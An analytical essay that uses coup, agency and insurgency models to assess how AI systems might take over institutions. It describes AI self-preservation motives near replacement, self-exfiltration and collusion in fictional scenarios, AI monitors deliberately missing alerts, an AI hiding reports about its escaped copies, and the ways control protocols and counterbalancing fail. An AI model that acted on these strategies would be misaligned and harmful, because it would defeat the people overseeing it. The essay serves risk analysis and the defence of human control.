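The economist Robin Hanson thinks a takeover through delegation is unlikely, based on economists' long study of agents whose interests differ from their employers'. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes AI systems that gain influence through the work people give them. An agent who knows things the employer can't see may collect an agency rent, a gain beyond what it would take to hire the agent if the employer could see everything. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI doubled what people got done, they would lose about twice as much to imperfect agents but still be much better off.

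Hanson adds that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing a minister to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with a cleverer minister, let alone worst with the cleverest one possible. Hanson thinks anyone who believes AI is different has to show why.

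Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too*, replies that ministers sometimes depose child monarchs, and that economists rarely if ever list this as an agency problem. A commenter pointed out that the useful comparison is with how often adult rulers are deposed, since an adviser has a greater advantage over a child. That is the right test, and single cases, such as Qutuz deposing Aybak's young son in Egypt in 1259, can't settle it.

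Economic models can't settle the question either, because most of them assume that overthrow is impossible. In a typical model, the principal knows every action the agent could take, though not which one it has chosen, and the courts enforce their contract. This excludes an agent who does something the principal never imagined, or who takes over the courts. The economist Daniel Garrett describes a principal who rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide. She assumes that it will capture and store the gas, but it knows of a chemical reaction that would also remove the gas and would kill everyone. Garrett suggests that economists give such cases little attention because the result is so immediate, and warns against reading their theory as proof that they can't happen.

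Models in which the principal is less rational than the agent are also rare. Economists who study limited rationality more often treat the agent as the less rational party, for example when a company exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with. The relationship between people and a superhuman AI is the reverse, and Hanson's child monarch falls outside most of the theory he relies on. Results in this field also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so a finding of modest rents in one setting doesn't establish much about another.

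Christiano doesn't think his scenario requires unusually large rents. Suppose AI raises a country's annual income from 100 to 200 and keeps 10 of it. People are 90 better off, so by Hanson's standard the delegation has gone well. But they now share the country with a competitor that has 10 a year to spend, and how it uses that money is not part of the agency rent. Similarly, an employee who uses savings to buy a gun and shoot the boss hasn't collected an unusually high wage. Deployed AI systems own no property, so their rents would have to take other forms, such as computing power, wider permissions or influence over the next model.

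Agency theory can still help estimate how large those rents might be. They tend to be larger when work is complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when a principal can choose among many similar agents. Because AI is easy to copy, competition should increase and keep rents down, provided the copies actually compete with each other. Hanson's argument is a good answer to the claim that cleverer agents must make people steadily poorer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether well-placed agents would eventually turn on people.

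### Whether a strong AI needs a position

A simpler objection is that whether an AI could defeat humanity depends only on its capability, not on whether it starts inside an institution such as a government ministry.

This objection assumes that an insider needs as much capability as an outsider. Suppose capability is a single number, and an AI needs 100 to take over from outside but only 60 from inside. Position then decides the outcome only for systems between 60 and 100. If capability doubled once a year, AI would spend about nine months in that range. If it doubled every three months, AI would spend just over two months there. The objection is therefore stronger if progress is very fast, though two months could be long enough for a takeover.

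An AI's position can also make it more capable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Most of these are skills a system must learn, but an institution can grant access to a system that has learned nothing new. Axios also notes that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the need for the other skills is no reason for complacency.

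The other half of the objection has some merit, because an inside position is of little use to an AI that can't understand the institution around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI but misunderstood how the company scored them, and an AI in a ministry could similarly misunderstand who has to approve an order.

Even a very capable AI might prefer to stay inside the company that built it. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned AI called Agent-4 is better than the best humans at hacking, biology and much else. It expects its American developer, OpenBrain, to discover its aims, but treats copying itself out of the company as a last resort. Outside, it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if someone caught it. Instead, it uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to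 let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy allies with China's leading AI.

In one fictional scenario, an AI called Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet after the US government orders its shutdown, and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries turn down an American offer of a rival AI and start using Agent-4, and many governments later put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles. The two misaligned AIs still estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and negotiate a deal instead. As fiction, this is evidence only of what its writers find plausible, but they evidently don't think that superhuman ability makes allies and computing power unnecessary.

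The objection holds for an AI capable enough to build its own factories and weapons before anyone noticed, because it wouldn't need a position in government. But it would still have started on its developer's computers, which is a kind of inside position, and the developer would have had some chance to stop it there.

### Four published scenarios

Scenarios of AI takeover differ in where the AI starts and in whether people can see a break between the old order and the new one. In the first part of Christiano's essay, institutions pursue whatever is easy to measure. The police reduce complaints instead of crime, and advisers persuade investors that their money has done good. People lose influence without agreeing that something has gone wrong. In the second part, influence-seeking systems become entrenched and then fail together. An automated company might run off with its money, or a law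 enforcement system might resist being shut down.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of officials and spreads through government and industry before it kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company discovers the misalignment and shuts the AI down. *AI 2040*, a later scenario by some of the same people, describes these outcomes as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

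Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a different fictional takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable gets copies of itself out of its developer's control, makes money and works through people who don't know what they are helping. It later releases an engineered disease, and people give AI more work and more computing power in the search for treatments.

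| Scenario | Where the AI starts | Where it gains power | What people can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What failure looks like" | Inside companies and public agencies | In the same places | No break at first, possibly a sudden breakdown later |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Inside its developer | Inside government and industry | No break until the killing starts |
| Sable | Inside its developer | Outside, through hidden copies and human helpers, then through work people give to AI | An epidemic, but not who caused it |
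| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Inside its developer | Inside the governments that agree to use it | A shutdown, a leak and a drone attack, but not the deal that follows |

None of these AIs starts as an outsider, though Sable soon becomes one. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* groups *AI 2027* with Yudkowsky and Soares's book as quick "rogue AI" events. That grouping is reasonable if speed is what matters. For someone planning a defence, the "race" ending of *AI 2027* is in some ways closer to Christiano's essay, because officials in both would have to distrust systems they had chosen to use. The table can't show which kind of takeover is more likely, since it covers only a few writers' scenarios, two of which come from the same circle.

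The 2026 scenario shows that a visible event can mislead the public. Its public climax is an arms-control treaty. Most people greet the treaty with relief, and officials tell them that the fears about Agent-4 were exaggerated. Only the highest levels of the US government know that the AIs have also divided up the rest of the universe, with three-quarters going to the two misaligned AIs.

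## Models of coups and of rulers who depend on armed servants

The treaty in the Agent-4 scenario goes smoothly because almost nobody knows who has won. Human coups also depend on who people believe is winning, and political scientists have modelled how those beliefs decide the outcome. Economists have studied how a ruler can stay safe from armed servants who are strong enough to be useful. Both groups were modelling people, and some of their assumptions don't hold for an AI.

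### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some military coups succeed and others fail. Luttwak and others liken a coup to a battle, which the stronger and better-organised side wins. Other scholars treat it as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes his definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

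When a coup begins, a colonel who picks the losing side may be shot, and his soldiers may die fighting others in the same army. He cares more about joining the winning side than the side he prefers, so he tries to guess what the other colonels will do while they try to guess what he will do. Singh interviewed officers in Ghana about seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of them told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they had thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their men. These motives would also explain why coups kill so few people, since officers won't sacrifice soldiers to a lost cause.

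Plotters therefore have to persuade the fence-sitters that the coup has already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". Seizing the radio station lets them announce that the whole army is with them, which may become true once enough officers believe it. Listing the government's crimes wastes the airtime. In August 1991 the Soviet hardliners had far more force than their opponents, but Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt their own troops and called off the attack on parliament.

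A game like this can end in two ways, because everyone joins if they all expect the coup to succeed and nobody joins if they all expect it to fail, and either expectation then proves correct. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a standard method to work out which will happen. Let b be what each participant gains from a successful coup and k what each loses in a failed one. Someone who puts the chance of success at p should join if pb is greater than (1 − p)k. Nobody knows exactly what share of potential participants, θ (theta), is needed to bring the regime down, but each person has a private estimate of it.

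If the estimates are very precise, someone who is exactly undecided still can't tell whether the others' estimates are a little higher or a little lower, so every level of turnout seems equally likely to them. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. This person is undecided when (1 − θ)b equals θk, which gives θ = b/(b + k). Regimes that need a smaller share than this will fall, and the rest will survive.

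If b and k are equal, a regime falls when plotters need less than half the officers. If k drops to a quarter of b, the figure rises to 80 per cent. A government that was safe because its opponents needed 70 per cent of the officers would now fall because backing the losing side had become less dangerous, even though the government was no weaker or less popular.

### Rank and success

Singh collected all 471 known military coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He found that coups do better where earlier ones have succeeded, and that the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleader. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, find an even larger gap between ranks in newer data for 1950 to 2017.

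| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers, who already belonged to the political leadership | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers, who did not | 286 | 83 | 29% |

Albrecht and colleagues classify coup plotters by their political position rather than their rank. They count Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, because the plotters were political outsiders. Nasser was still a colonel when he moved against that general in 1954, but they count him as an elite officer because by then he sat on the ruling junta. Political position is more useful than rank for a comparison with AI, since no AI has a rank and some AIs already work very close to the people who govern.

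Singh's explanation is that senior officers have the connections and influence to make a coup's success look certain. Sutton (2016), in a review of the book also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that they may simply command more force. Singh's data can't easily separate the two explanations. Colonels and majors run the fighting units, which counts against Sutton's reading, but a chief of staff can give orders to all those units at once.

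### Tokyo, Berlin and Istanbul

Orbach finds Singh's theory useful but the evidence for it lopsided. Singh starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of the eight cases he studied closely come from Ghana. Orbach has written about two of the omitted coups and thinks both cast doubt on Singh's claims that ideology and civilians hardly matter.

In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated several leaders and waited for the generals to join them. For a few hours it looked as if the undecided might. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the coup and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals didn't act. Most officers considered him divine, and the rebels' support disappeared. In Germany in July 1944, the plotters told other officers that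 the whole army had joined them. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, this no longer sounded credible, because everyone assumed that soldiers would not act against him while he lived.

These cases change Singh's theory more than they refute it. German officers who privately hated Hitler still had to consider what their men believed, so ideology affected the officers by shaping what each expected of the others. Ideology also limits what plotters can make people believe.

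The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 fits Singh's theory less well. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a statement read on air, much as Singh would advise. President Erdoğan then appeared on CNN Türk by phone video call and asked his supporters to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and it failed. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is dated, because nobody can silence every channel in a modern country, and that Singh should reconsider his claim that street protests don't stop coups.

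In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh explains the failure by the plotters' handling of the media. They shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had been on it, and they had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which lacked credibility because nobody knew who was behind the coup. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the plotters made a more basic mistake by failing to arrest the president or the prime minister. But a theory that can explain any failed coup by a flaw in the message is hard to test. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar complaint about Singh's account of Ghana in 1967. Singh says the plotters there nearly won by controlling information, but the attempt ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

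Baker and colleagues' data also suggest that civilian participation affects whether a coup succeeds. Of 82 attempts with substantial popular participation, 71 (87 per cent) succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of ordinary attempts. But crowds may come out because a coup is already winning, just as Singh's colonels join the side they expect to win.

### Fence-sitters in an AI takeover

If an AI tried to take power, the fence-sitters would be whoever could still stop it. Some would be officers and ministers, and others would be people who have never thought of themselves as holding power, such as the engineer who can revoke the AI's credentials or the manager of the data centre it runs in. Other AI systems that hold posts would also be fence-sitters, and copies of the same model might all make the same choice.

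Suppose the engineer sees something odd in the logs at night. If she shuts the system down, she has done her job well if her colleagues agree with her, but otherwise she has cut off a hospital or a payments network for nothing and may lose her job. Her decision therefore depends on whether she expects them to back her. The formula for θ applies to defenders as well as plotters, with k now the loss from raising an alarm that nobody else supports. An institution can easily reduce that loss by promising not to punish honest false alarms.

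An AI that already carries an institution's messages wouldn't have to seize a radio station, but it would have trouble using one the way Singh describes. A general who claims the army's support is believable because people know who he is. An announcement from an AI would be even less convincing than the anonymous statement in Turkey. The AI could fake a general's voice, but the real general might turn up on another channel, as Erdoğan did. It would probably do better to convince everyone that nothing was happening, because officers who don't know there is a coup don't choose a side, and routine work continues, including whatever the AI needs done.

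People also have less to gain from joining. A colonel who backs a successful junta can hope to run a ministry, while someone who helps an AI gets a promise that no court would enforce, from a partner that may soon have no use for people. If b is zero or less, Baker and colleagues' model predicts no coup at all, because nobody wants to take part. An openly hostile AI would therefore find few human allies who understood what they were joining. It could still use people who thought they were helping a company or a politician, and it might recruit other AI systems, whose gains could be different.

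### Plotters choose when to move

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coup attempts have become rarer since the 1970s, when there were about a dozen a year, but about half still succeed. We would expect the success rate to have fallen if governments had simply become harder to overthrow.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) attributes the steady success rate to plotters waiting until their prospects justify the risk of execution. When governments become stronger, plotters wait longer, and the attempts that do happen have about the same odds as before. The success rate therefore reflects how much plotters stand to gain and lose, not how strong the regimes are. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* supports the first step of this argument, finding that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup.

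Baker and colleagues get a lower figure, 45 per cent, because they count the Cline Center's conspiracies as failed attempts. Capozza's argument depends only on the rate being stable, so the lower figure does little to weaken it.

Capozza also holds that a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and proximity to the ruler. Numbers add nothing, so a mob does not count as a small coup. If the same is true of AI, a model gains very little weight from a hundred million chatbot conversations. A few copies that route a general staff's orders would have much more, even without arms. Counting users or deployments would then be a poor way to measure the danger.

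Losers in a coup often face a purge, and in Capozza's model this makes undecided people rush to join early instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, but if they seem too savage, people see no reason to put them in power. Similarly, selective terror protects a regime but indiscriminate terror brings it down, presumably because people who may be purged anyway gain little from staying loyal.

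Developers could make the second mistake with AI. If a laboratory's policy is to delete every copy of a model, or a whole family of models, whenever one copy misbehaves, a copy that cares about surviving is no safer for behaving well. Deleting only the copies that misbehave would give it a reason to behave well. But the laboratory often can't tell which copies are safe, and leaving a dangerous one running could be far worse than deleting a harmless one. I don't know of a fully satisfactory solution, and Capozza's rulers didn't have one either.

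### A simple rule for timing

A simple calculation, much cruder than Capozza's model, illustrates how much the timing depends on the plotter's circumstances. Let p be the chance of success, B the gain from success, D the loss from failure, and W what the plotter expects to get by waiting for now. The plotter should move if pB − (1 − p)D is at least W, or equivalently, once p reaches (D + W)/(B + D).

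| Plotter's situation | B | D | W | Lowest p at which to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much to lose as to gain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Little to lose | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| Little to lose, but a secure and valuable position | 10 | 1 | 5 | 55% |
| About to be replaced, which is as bad as failing | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0% |

The rule offers another explanation for the gap between elite and combat officers. If plotters move as soon as the odds are good enough, a success rate of 76 per cent suggests plotters who are comfortable where they are and act only when success is likely. With W at zero, they would stand to lose about three times as much from failure as they would gain from success. A rate of 29 per cent suggests plotters with about two-fifths as much to lose as to gain. On this reading, elite officers succeed more often because they wait for better odds, not because of their influence or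 their tanks. The data can't rule out that junior officers overrate their chances, which would produce the same gap.

A deployed AI with a secure position resembles the third row. Its influence may be growing as institutions give it more work, and a failed attempt would end that growth, so it has good reason to wait. A long period without any attempt is therefore weak evidence that well-placed systems are safe. The first attempts people see are more likely to come from systems with weak positions or poor judgement, and people would learn little from defeating them about how a patient system would fare.

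Imminent replacement, by contrast, lowers the threshold. Turanshah's officers killed him because they were about to be replaced, and AI developers replace their models far more often than sultans replaced officers. A model has a low W if it expects to be retired within months and succeeded by a model with different aims. If retirement is as bad for its aims as failure would be, W equals −D and the threshold is zero however large D is. Threatening to delete such a model doesn't deter it, because it expects an equally bad outcome anyway.

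All this assumes that the model has goals that extend beyond its own replacement. A model that aims only to finish its current task has no reason to oppose being replaced. A model with lasting goals may have no reason to either, if it expects its successor to share them. Developers who worry about lasting goals can replace a model without warning, and they can also make retirement less final, for instance by keeping the model's weights.

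### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know, when they decide how strong an army to build, that it may later turn on them. In their model, the army seizes power if it gains more from doing so than from serving. The government therefore has to weigh the protection an army provides against the risk of a coup. According to iiG's *The Economics of the Military*, the work aims to understand how societies come to settle this trade-off differently.

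An army that a ruler needs can also profit without staging a coup. Svolik describes how soldiers who become indispensable demand a share of the spoils. Honduras's army won complete control of its own budget and senior appointments after it brought a president to power in 1954. Governments and armies bargain by raising the risk of a coup that neither side wants. Some rulers avoid the problem by keeping their armies weak. Tunisia's Ben Ali, who had taken power in a coup himself, kept his army small and short of equipment.

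An AI can't bargain like this. A general can hint at a coup and keep his job, but an AI that did so would probably be switched off the same day. It can gain concessions only if people grant them for other reasons, which they often do because a system with more access does better work. Grievances, demands and rumours come before many human coups and warn the ruler, but an AI that can't bargain has every reason to avoid them.

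The political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged the dilemma itself in 2015. They assume that whoever takes over the state must also face its enemies. Soldiers who overthrow the government during a serious war must then win that war, perhaps with an army damaged by the coup. A greater threat therefore makes power less attractive and the soldiers more loyal. In their model, disloyalty comes from disagreement about the threat. If the ruler fears an invasion that the generals know to be unlikely, he gives them a large army but too little reason to stay loyal.

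This is a good argument about generals, but much of it depends on soldiers needing the country they defend. An AI might not care who holds the border provinces. Rival armies could also buy the same model, or their different models could reach an agreement. The argument still holds where a hostile foreign AI would destroy the domestic one. The part about disagreement becomes more worrying, because a government that uses AI to assess threats would get its estimate from the servant whose loyalty depends on that estimate.

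Jack Paine, another political scientist, pointed out in 2022 that guards can also be disloyal by standing aside while somebody else removes the ruler, as Romania's army did in 1989. Whether they stand aside depends on how they expect to fare under the next government. Professional soldiers have less reason to defend the present government because any government would want to employ them. A ruler who fears a popular revolt may therefore prefer a less capable force whose fate is tied to his own.

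Standing aside is even easier for an AI. Everyone can see a regiment that stays in its barracks, but an AI monitor that deliberately misses one alert in ten just looks slightly worse at its job. OpenAI's monitors largely failed to detect GPT-6 Astra's weak work on safety research, and that model apparently had no plan. In the timing rule, D is close to zero for a guard who can stand aside without anyone knowing it was deliberate. RAND's players wanted AI systems to fight off other AI systems, and those defenders would have this option as soon as they were deployed.

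### Why well-armed armies attempt fewer coups

The dilemma implies that stronger armies should attempt more coups. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) tested this with data from 1979 to 2019 and found that armies with more tanks and armoured vehicles per soldier were less likely to attempt a coup.

Choulis and colleagues consider two explanations. New equipment may keep officers happy and busy, which is why the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their armies "toys". But tanks make even contented officers more dangerous, so Choulis and colleagues give more weight to the second explanation. If some units join a coup and others resist, heavy weapons make the fighting between them much bloodier, so officers who aren't sure of one another's support are more reluctant to start a coup.

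This finding fits Singh's account, in which officers hold back because they don't want to kill their comrades or wreck their own army, but it applies poorly to AI. A misaligned AI might not care about either, and copies that could predict one another would have less fear of ending up on opposite sides. The finding is therefore not a reason to think that heavily armed AI is safer than lightly armed AI. Mechanisation has a drawback even for human rulers. Earlier studies found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, so a government that buys tanks may be reducing the danger of a coup but increasing the danger from insurgents.

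### Competent viziers

Some rulers deal with the danger by choosing less competent servants. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a vizier judges how dangerous the ruler's enemies are. An enemy offers the vizier a reward for treason, and the vizier accepts if treason seems likely to benefit him. The ruler can promise rewards for loyalty, but nobody can make him keep his word, and he can't punish the vizier if the plot succeeds.

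Suppose a vizier gains 10 if a plot against the dictator succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, so he needs at least an even chance of success to join. Half of all plots have an 80 per cent chance and the other half 10 per cent. A mediocre vizier can't tell them apart, so he gives every plot a 45 per cent chance and always stays loyal. A competent vizier recognises the strong plots and joins them, using the same knowledge that makes him useful to the dictator. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, will choose loyal but mediocre viziers over competent ones.

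AI developers can't easily make the same choice, because customers pay for competence and a laboratory that sold deliberately mediocre models would soon go out of business. But they can make it for particular jobs. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed having a weaker model, which developers can trust because it isn't able to plot, check the work of a stronger one they don't trust. This resembles the dictator's solution and has the same drawback, since the weaker model misses more than a stronger checker would, and the gap between the two models grows as the stronger one improves.

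A vizier's general competence came with knowledge of the court, but a model can be excellent at its work and have very little information about how people are checking it, as was true of the Hugging Face agents. Developers, unlike a sultan, should be able to preserve some of this gap by keeping details of the monitoring out of the model's training data and working files. That gets harder as institutions connect the model to their email and internal documents, which is also what makes it most useful to them.

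In Egorov and Sonin's model, a servant's loyalty depends on what he would gain from treason. An AI whose training has given it the aims its developers wanted gains nothing from treason, and more competence only makes it a better servant. The result therefore applies if alignment fails, and it includes no estimate of how often alignment will fail.

### Power-sharing and personal rule

Svolik's theory concerns a ruler who is becoming too strong for his allies. No dictator commands enough resources to govern alone, so he shares power with a ruling coalition of generals, party leaders and others. He is always tempted to take some of their share. No court can make him keep the bargain, and violence settles disputes in the end, so the allies can deter him only by threatening to remove him.

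The allies' threat to rebel is imperfect because they can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, or sometimes even that the dictator has taken any power from them, and they may die if it fails. So they tolerate small power grabs. Each successful grab strengthens the dictator and makes the next rebellion less likely to work. Somebody usually stops him along the way, but a few dictators gain so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls this stage established autocracy, and the earlier stage, in which allies can still rebel, contested autocracy. Stalin began as the first among equals and eventually could have any Soviet official killed. The inner circle rarely overthrows an established autocrat. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

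In Svolik's model, the AI fits the part of the ruler better than that of the treacherous ally. Suppose the staff of a ministry could remove its AI system with a 90 per cent chance of success, and each new permission lowers that by 10 points. No single permission is worth a fight, but after five of them the chance is 40 per cent, and staff who would have won easily at the start may now decide not to try. The AI doesn't need to seize permissions as Stalin seized power, because the staff grant them. Svolik's mechanism works in either case, since it depends on the threat of removal weakening with each step.

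Institutions can restrain a dictator. When a politburo meets regularly under fixed rules, its members can see whether the leader is following them, and small misunderstandings are less likely to turn into coups. But the rules bind only a leader whom the others could remove. China's collective leadership restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, who were far more powerful than their colleagues. The equivalent for AI would be a regular review of every permission a system holds. By Svolik's reasoning, such a review is worth having only while the reviewers can still switch the system off. Excellent records would not help a ministry restrain an AI it can't do without, just as regular meetings would not have helped the politburo restrain Mao.

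Svolik assumes that a dictator and his allies have no independent authority to enforce their agreements. This is too pessimistic for most of the institutions that now use AI, because in a democracy courts and legislatures can act as that authority. They can order a ministry to give up an AI system even if its staff would rather keep it. But they can do little to enforce a bargain with the AI itself, which can't own property, pay a fine or sue if people break their side of the bargain.

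### Rival forces and rival suppliers

Coup-proofing refers to arrangements that make it hard for insiders to seize power. The best-known method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler splits the armed forces into rival organisations, such as a regular army, a presidential guard and a militarised police. Plotters in one organisation then have to defeat or win over the others.

The evidence for coup-proofing is mixed. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival forces. But the army's resentment of these forces can provoke a coup attempt, and a coup against divided forces is more likely to grow into a civil war. Choulis and colleagues note that dividing an army also makes it less effective. Baker and colleagues estimate that governments with more coup-proofing appear, if anything, weaker.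 They suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of weakness, since governments adopt it when they expect a coup. The estimate is imprecise, and in one version of the model it is indistinguishable from noise, so it doesn't prove that coup-proofing fails.

An institution that buys AI from several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, reproduces part of this. Models from different companies are less likely to share a hidden aim than copies of one model, and they may find it harder to trust each other. If each of two systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is 1 per cent. If disloyalty comes from something all developers do in training, that chance could be close to 10 per cent.

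Whether a second supplier helps depends on how the institution divides the work. Adding one cuts the risk of a seizure of power from 10 per cent to 1 per cent if the seizure needs both systems, but raises it to 19 per cent if either system could do it alone. Rulers who counterbalance make sure that no single force can hold the capital. A ministry that gives two AI systems full access to the same network, so that it can switch between them when one is down, gains a backup but also adds a second system that might try to seize power.

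A counterweight must also be able to stop a coup. A presidential guard has its own barracks, weapons and commander, and it can fight. A second AI that only reviews the first one's output can raise an alarm, but somebody else has to act on it. Giving the second AI the power to cut off the first would make it a real counterweight, but it would then need watching too. Rival models also often run in the same data centres, so one break-in or compromised administrator could reach them all.

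Human forces watch each other partly out of jealousy. The guard wants the army's budget and would be glad to catch it plotting. AI systems from rival companies have no such motive unless somebody trains it into them, and the Hugging Face agents cooperated readily across different models. The companies themselves are rivals, though, and a supplier that could win a contract by exposing faults in a competitor's model would look hard for them, if the customer gave it enough access to find any.

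Introducing a rival is also risky. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to split their forces when the army may retaliate, and argues that timing is essential. In the timing rule, a new rival lowers W for the existing force, which can see its position getting worse. Counterbalancing an AI is safest when the institution first deploys it, because the AI has little to defend and the institution can still divide permissions without taking any away.

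## Models of rebels and of divide and rule, applied to a partial incumbent

Models of coups assume the attacker already holds a post. An AI copy that has escaped its developer holds no post, and would have to survive outside every institution before it could threaten one. Social scientists model human rebels in that position differently from coup plotters. They have also modelled unpopular rulers who stay in power because their opponents fail to act together. A deployed AI could benefit from the same failure even if it has few of a ruler's other powers.

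### Insurgency as a contest for information

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models an insurgency like the one in Iraq, where the government and its American allies had far more firepower than the rebels. Government and American forces could stop almost any attack they knew about beforehand, but they often had no warning. Some civilians knew who the rebels were. In Anbar province, residents had known for years before a number of local leaders decided, in late spring 2006, to share what they knew. Violence there spiked in June and July, then fell steadily through the end of 2007.

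The model has three players. The government chooses how much to spend on services (g) and how much military effort to make, while the rebels choose how much violence to attempt (v). Civilians then decide whether to inform on the rebels. They may prefer rebel rule, and n measures how strongly. In the basic version, they get the services only if the government controls their area and suffer from the violence only if the rebels control it. They therefore inform when n is less than g + v.

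Neither side knows n when it makes its choice. Suppose n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that the government gains control 80 per cent of the time when civilians inform and never when they don't. With g at 3 and v at 2, civilians inform half the time, so the government has a 40 per cent chance of control. If the damage from successful violence equals v, the rebels can expect to do 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. More violence does more damage but also creates more informants. Leaving aside what the rebels spend or lose in attacks, their best choice is a v of 4.75, with expected damage of about 1.8. If the government raises g to 5, their best choice falls to 3.75, so even a government that cared nothing for civilians would have a reason to provide services.

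Berman and colleagues tested this on 104 Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2008. Districts that received more reconstruction money generally had more violence, but the model predicts this pattern if governments spend most where violence is easiest for rebels. They conclude that money spent by local military commanders reduced violence, especially through small projects and after the beginning of 2007, but they found little evidence that other reconstruction spending did. To support the assumption that governments withdraw services from disloyal areas, they cite a survey of 210 officers and officials who ran the equivalent programme in Afghanistan. Of these, 61 per cent would halt a project if local people gave more support to the government's enemies.

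The rebels in this model start without any office, hidden among other people and certain to lose an open fight. An escaped AI on rented computers would be in much the same position. It would look like any other customer, and a company that identified it could switch off the machine. Data-centre staff, payment companies and anyone it hired might inform on it.

A careful AI would give these people little reason to inform. If it paid its bills and harmed nobody, v would be zero, and a company that valued the AI's business at 2 would keep quiet unless the authorities offered more than 2 for reporting it. They could offer a reward or protection from lawsuits over false alarms. Berman and colleagues note that private payments to informants can undermine their anonymity. An AI with access to payment records would make this problem worse.

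The model also requires that somebody knows what the rebels are doing and that the government can act on a tip, and both conditions could fail. A copy of the AI may run unnoticed, so that nobody can report it. A tip may lead to one machine while copies keep running in other countries, and RAND's players doubted that the government could shut down even the infected machines it knew about. Berman and colleagues distinguish Iraq from rural African insurgencies, where the government often lacks the force to act on what civilians tell it.

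A partial incumbent causes another problem because it may handle the tips itself. Suppose the police use an AI to sort reports from the public, and it secretly discards half of those about its own escaped copies. In the numerical example, the government's chance of control would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, even though civilians informed as often as before. One copy inside an institution and another outside could therefore be much harder to deal with than two copies outside.

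### Revolt as a threshold process

The economist Timur Kuran proposed a different model in 1989 to explain why revolutions so often surprise even the people who take part. Many people who hate a regime pretend to support it because open opposition is dangerous. The danger shrinks as more people join, so each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must already openly oppose the regime before that person will.

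Suppose ten people have protest thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, which brings open opposition to 10 per cent, but everyone else needs at least 20. If an insult from a policeman then lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins. Opposition reaches 20 per cent, which brings in the next person, and the revolt grows until nine of the ten are protesting. The day before the insult, an observer would have seen one protester and a stable regime.

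Kuran's challengers start outside power, scattered and unorganised, without knowing one another's views. The model therefore requires no leader or rebel army, and it does not cover how a crowd would defeat soldiers who stayed loyal.

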